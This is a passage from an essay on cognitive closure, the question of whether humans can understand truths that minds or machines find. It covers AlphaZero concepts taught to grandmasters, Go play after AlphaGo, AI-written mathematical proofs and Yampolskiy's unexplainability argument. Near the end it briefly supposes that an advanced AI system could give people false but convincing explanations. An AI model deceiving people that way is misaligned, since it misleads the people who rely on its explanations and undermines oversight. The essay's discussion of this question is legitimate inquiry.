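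If people had a true theory of consciousness that they couldn't grasp, each side could claim to be right. Vlerick and Boudry would say that McGinn had been refuted, because he claims that people can't reach the theory. But McGinn also said, in a passage they quote, that he wanted to "take the magic out of the link between consciousness and the brain". He could reply that a theory people couldn't grasp wouldn't do that, however good its predictions were.

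Vlerick and Boudry reply that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth. They compare it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. You can know that the lines are equal even though they never look it. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know the truth about consciousness, but McGinn wants consciousness to make sense, and Vlerick and Boudry concede by this reply that it may never do so. Mysterians should say whether they mean that no theory is available to us or only that some truths will never make sense to us. Quantum mechanics is one of their best examples of a truth that may never make sense, but it is also evidence against inferring from bafflement that no theory is available.

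In a footnote, Vlerick and Boudry add that they haven't shown that the human mind can represent everything, only that McGinn's argument fails.

### Whether mathematics itself is the limit

Vlerick and Boudry take comfort in people's ability to write equations for things they can't imagine, but Wolpert suspects that the equations are part of the problem. Every statement in human mathematics, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite list. Every proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists state their theories in mathematics. Human language has the same form, and people developed it, as Wolpert puts it, for chatting around the campfire after a mastodon hunt. It would be remarkably lucky if this form also suited the whole of reality.

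Wolpert compares people to ants that could state the rules of the universe only in pheromone trails. Such ants might congratulate themselves on having exactly the right equipment, because they could never conceive of anything their trails left out. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't answer or understand our questions, or even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether people are likewise unable to conceive of something, as basic as questions and answers, that they would need in order to understand the world.

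Another of his examples is category theory, which describes almost every field of mathematics in terms of objects and arrows between them. Many mathematicians admire it because it seems to reveal a simple order beneath the subject. Wolpert suggests that the fields may look alike because humans, with their simple minds, invented them all.

Wolpert's own essay is a finite string of symbols, so if he is right, it may leave out something that would refute it. He accepts this, but says the mere possibility that an argument is wrong is not a reason to reject it. Mathematicians still trust their theorems, even though Gödel proved that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove its own consistency. Wolpert's reply is fair, but his opponents can use the same reasoning against him, since truths that symbols can't express being merely possible is not a reason to believe in them.

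One objection is that something inconceivable can make no difference to us. He replies that it might have effects we observe. Physicists treat some events as random and some constants of nature as arbitrary, but a mind with different cognitive abilities might know the reasons for both.

A universalist can answer that finite strings aren't unique to humans. A digital recording stores a symphony as a string of ones and zeros, even though music isn't a language and the symphony wasn't composed in binary. According to present physics, a brain of limited size and energy can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, so a long enough string of digits could describe any state of an alien's brain. People can also use symbols to describe ants' pheromone trails, whereas ants, as far as anyone knows, can't use trails to describe what people write.

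Wolpert would question whether present physics is a fair test, because people wrote it in symbols too. In his essay, he asks whether symbols can describe the whole physical universe. Neither side can settle this question now, though he suggests asking more intelligent beings if we ever meet or build any.

A bigger problem for the universalist is that a person can record a thought without understanding it. Someone who wrote down the state of an alien's brain in digits would have the alien's theory on paper but would understand it no better than Searle understood Chinese.

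Wolpert is less convincing when he discusses infinity. Logicians have studied languages with infinitely long sentences, but he points out that they describe these languages in ordinary finite ones. He concludes that people can only refer to such things and can't conceive of them, in the sense of holding them whole and directly in their minds. But logicians prove true theorems about infinite sentences, so they have true theories of things they can't take in all at once, as Vlerick and Boudry would expect.

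### Three meanings of "humans can understand it"

The sentence can mean that a person could carry out every step, given unlimited time and paper. If all minds compute, then in this sense we could understand anything that any mind understands. But in the same sense, Yudkowsky's dog could understand it too, and Searle would understand Chinese. Updike surely meant more than this when he doubted that people could ever understand why there is a universe.

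More often, people mean by "understanding" that human beings could find a true theory, know what it was about, and test and use it with help from colleagues and machines. Nobody has shown that any specific scientific or philosophical question is beyond us in this sense, or that every question is within reach. McGinn's bafflement doesn't show that a question is beyond us, and Wolpert raises the possibility without giving an example. Quantum mechanics is a reason for hope, since physicists found a theory that works so well without finding it intelligible.

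In the most demanding sense, understanding something means that one person can see for themselves why it is true. The pessimists are probably right about this kind of understanding. Human lives are short, and nothing guarantees that every truth has an explanation a person can follow while holding only about seven pieces in mind at once. A mind that could hold seventy might follow some explanations that none of us ever will. That would be enough to justify Updike's comparison with the dog, but it wouldn't support McGinn. He suspects that the explanation of consciousness is simple, so he can't attribute our failure to find it to limited memory.

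## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. Machines have since found chess ideas and mathematical proofs that people had missed. Each case is a small test of the pessimists' claim, because researchers can check whether people come to understand what the machine found.

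### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers, and the program searches ahead through possible moves. The researchers compared the line of play the program preferred with lines it considered and rejected. They looked for a list of weights, one for each number, and scored a position by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. A list counted as a candidate concept if the preferred line scored at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. The researchers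 favoured lists with many zeros, to keep out irrelevant information.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting candidates were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First they took an earlier version of the program that rarely chose the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether they could reconstruct each list more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

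The four grandmasters in the study were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to its preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

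| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the move "clever". On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none out of four to two out of four.

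When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions for comparison, and it learned much less from those. They had no control group for the grandmasters, who may have improved partly because the first round had taught them to expect strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility and describe the result as a proof of concept.

The study kept only concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which excluded any idea too hard to teach this way. It is good evidence that some of the machine's ideas are within human reach, but it can't measure how many are beyond it.

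It is also unclear how well anyone understood the concepts. The researchers found them hard to put into words, and admit that it isn't obvious what the example positions for a single concept have in common. A grandmaster may have picked up a feel for an idea that no one involved could state.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. By this measure, the quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

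Players also became more adventurous. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records. After 2016 these novel moves came earlier in the game and were better. Before then, they scored on average about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, but the gap later shrank to about 0.09.

Players probably did more than memorize the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested memorization, the simplest explanation for the improvement, in several ways. About 40% of the human moves matched the program's first choice, but the other 60% improved too. By the 21st move, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence, so players could hardly have memorized the right move, yet their play still improved at that stage. It also improved immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.

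A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, but a natural experiment helps. *Computers and chess masters*, a review article, describes a study in which Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. It also cites a study in which the improvement levelled off within two years, at about two percentage points per move. Players may have reached the limit of what they could learn from the programs, or they may have learned the easiest lessons first.

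The players' improvement carried over to positions they had never seen, so they must have learned something more general than a list of moves, though they may not know why their better moves are good. Some of a program's advantage can't be taught because it comes from calculating far more variations than a person can. Players who can't match that calculation lack speed and memory, but they may still understand the relevant concepts.

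*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems. In mathematics, machines began producing discoveries in large numbers only in the autumn of 2026.

### Proofs without readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and selected 372 groups of results, which the manuscripts cover. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

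*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems, and that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so detailed that a computer can check every step.

Corrections began within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the proofs that had not been checked in Lean.

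A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed this for the new results.

A correct Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean code and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, a mathematician studying the paper would be following a different argument from the one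 the computer checked.

The clearest case of knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why is a result about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics, which is half of another famous problem. Five outside physicists spent two weeks assessing the claim. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted it after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language.

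People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Experts had not yet verified the proof, and Kim didn't know whether anybody understood it, but the result spared him some technical difficulties in his own work.

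The same article says that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. 72news.ru, citing another Russian newspaper, adds that researchers verified the proof soon afterwards. Alpöge said that in mathematics today the answers often come before the explanations.

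So far, people have confirmed some of these results much faster than they have explained them, but it is too early to conclude that the explanations are beyond human understanding. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, ran to fewer than a hundred pages, and experts took about three years to work through it. They can't reasonably be expected to absorb 722 manuscripts in a few weeks.

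Some of the difficulty is bad writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone in the bin. A badly written proof isn't necessarily too deep for people to understand, and editing may help. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had people edit the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable.

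At least some of the new proofs also build on existing human ideas. The Yang–Mills proof uses techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that with ten Balabans it would have been solved by the 1990s. That suggests the field lacked people to do the work rather than ideas. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London likewise called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relied on structures that people had built. She also said that mathematicians need to know why a result is true, not just that it is true.

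In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in all 372 groups of results "if and when" they understood them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research. He mentions the alternative of leaving AI models to both understand and apply the ideas, but then nobody would find out whether people could have followed them.

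### Two predictions

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes two related claims about advanced AI systems in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The first, unexplainability, is that for some of a system's decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

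His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank lists all hundred facts and their weights, the customer learns nothing useful. If it mentions only the two most important, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed and might have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. An explanation has to be shorter than the full description of the system, but no method can shorten every possible description without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The theorem is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, not that the decisions of a successful AI system are among them.

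Requiring complete accuracy is a bigger problem. A doctor who says a patient died of a blocked artery has explained the death, despite leaving out nearly everything that was happening in the patient's body. By Yampolskiy's standard, nobody has ever completely understood a thunderstorm. The grandmaster who saw why the bishop move was clever would not meet it either, unless he could account for every variation AlphaZero had considered.

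Yampolskiy also argues that people couldn't understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored so high. But an IQ score doesn't show what a person could learn with enough time and help, and neither do the twin studies that Patel cited. Yampolskiy further argues that simpler machines can't do what more complex ones can. The reply about universal machines applies here too, since a person with pencil and paper can work through the same steps as a universal machine. He answers that in practice people are far more limited than a universal machine, which is true but makes the limit one of time and memory.

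Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, tend to assume the opposite, that people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalize to cases it has never seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Their case starts from the same idea of compression. A network can generalize only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and those regularities make a shorter description possible. A good explanation captures them. It must also be faithful to the network, matching both its answer and the steps it takes to get there. This directly addresses Yampolskiy's compression argument, because a network that generalizes is not a random string.

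But a short description may still be unintelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a computer file doesn't make it easier to understand, so they count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand. Pessimists doubt that such a compression always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true. That explains why researchers in the field would adopt the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

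The principle doesn't imply that people can understand networks that memorize answers or rely on a jumble of unreliable shortcuts. An optimist might attribute every failure to understand a network to one of these causes. Researchers can guard against that by first testing the network on new cases. If it does well on them and people still can't find out how, the failure counts against the principle.

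The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. People might understand how a network generally decides about mortgages and still be unable to follow all the influences on one decision. Yampolskiy and the optimists would then each be right by their own definitions. They disagree only if some of a network's general methods are beyond human understanding. The chess study modestly supports the optimists, but some exceptions would be enough to make Yampolskiy right, and the filtering may have removed them.

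### What would count as closure

A convincing example of cognitive closure would need an answer that people had confirmed without relying on the machine's explanation. Otherwise, they may be unable to follow the explanation because it is wrong. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, and very few mathematicians could follow the proof. Six years later Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, though Mochizuki disputes this. In mathematics, a proof checked by the software Lean would remove that doubt, provided it proved the right statement. In science, repeated experiments could do much the same.

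For a truth to be beyond human understanding, there must also be something in it to understand. Some theorems may be true only because each of a vast number of separate cases holds. The best evidence that a machine's explanation contains a usable idea would be that a second machine, previously unable to solve such problems, could solve new ones after receiving it. Schut and colleagues did something similar when they taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero before trying to teach it to grandmasters.

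Capable people would then have to fail despite years of training, computers, colleagues and the machine's best teaching, with lessons adapted to their mistakes. A second group should spend the same time on ordinary study. If the student machine kept learning from the lessons but the people who received them never did better than the second group, closure would be the most likely explanation. The experimenters should measure understanding by success on new problems, not by whether people felt they understood. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could give people false explanations that they found entirely convincing.

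Nobody has run such a test, and the failures so far are much weaker evidence than it would provide. The grandmasters did worse on two concepts after the lesson, but they had only four puzzles for each beforehand and about as many afterwards, so chance could easily explain the result. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and rejected its move in a similar puzzle afterwards. The researchers think this concept may be inherently difficult and may take more examples to learn. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

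In mathematics, people have had the new proofs for only a few weeks, and a model good at finding proofs may be bad at teaching them. Even after decades of failure, somebody might invent a notation that makes an impenetrable proof readable. The test could therefore show that closure is very likely, but not prove that people would never understand. It would still be much better evidence than anyone has now, because people would be trying under conditions where they ought to succeed if they could.

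The test would be much harder to apply to consciousness. Experimenters could check whether a machine's theory predicted what patients reported, but they have nothing like Lean to confirm that it explained why there is any experience at all. If they couldn't follow that part, they couldn't tell whether it was too deep for them or wrong.
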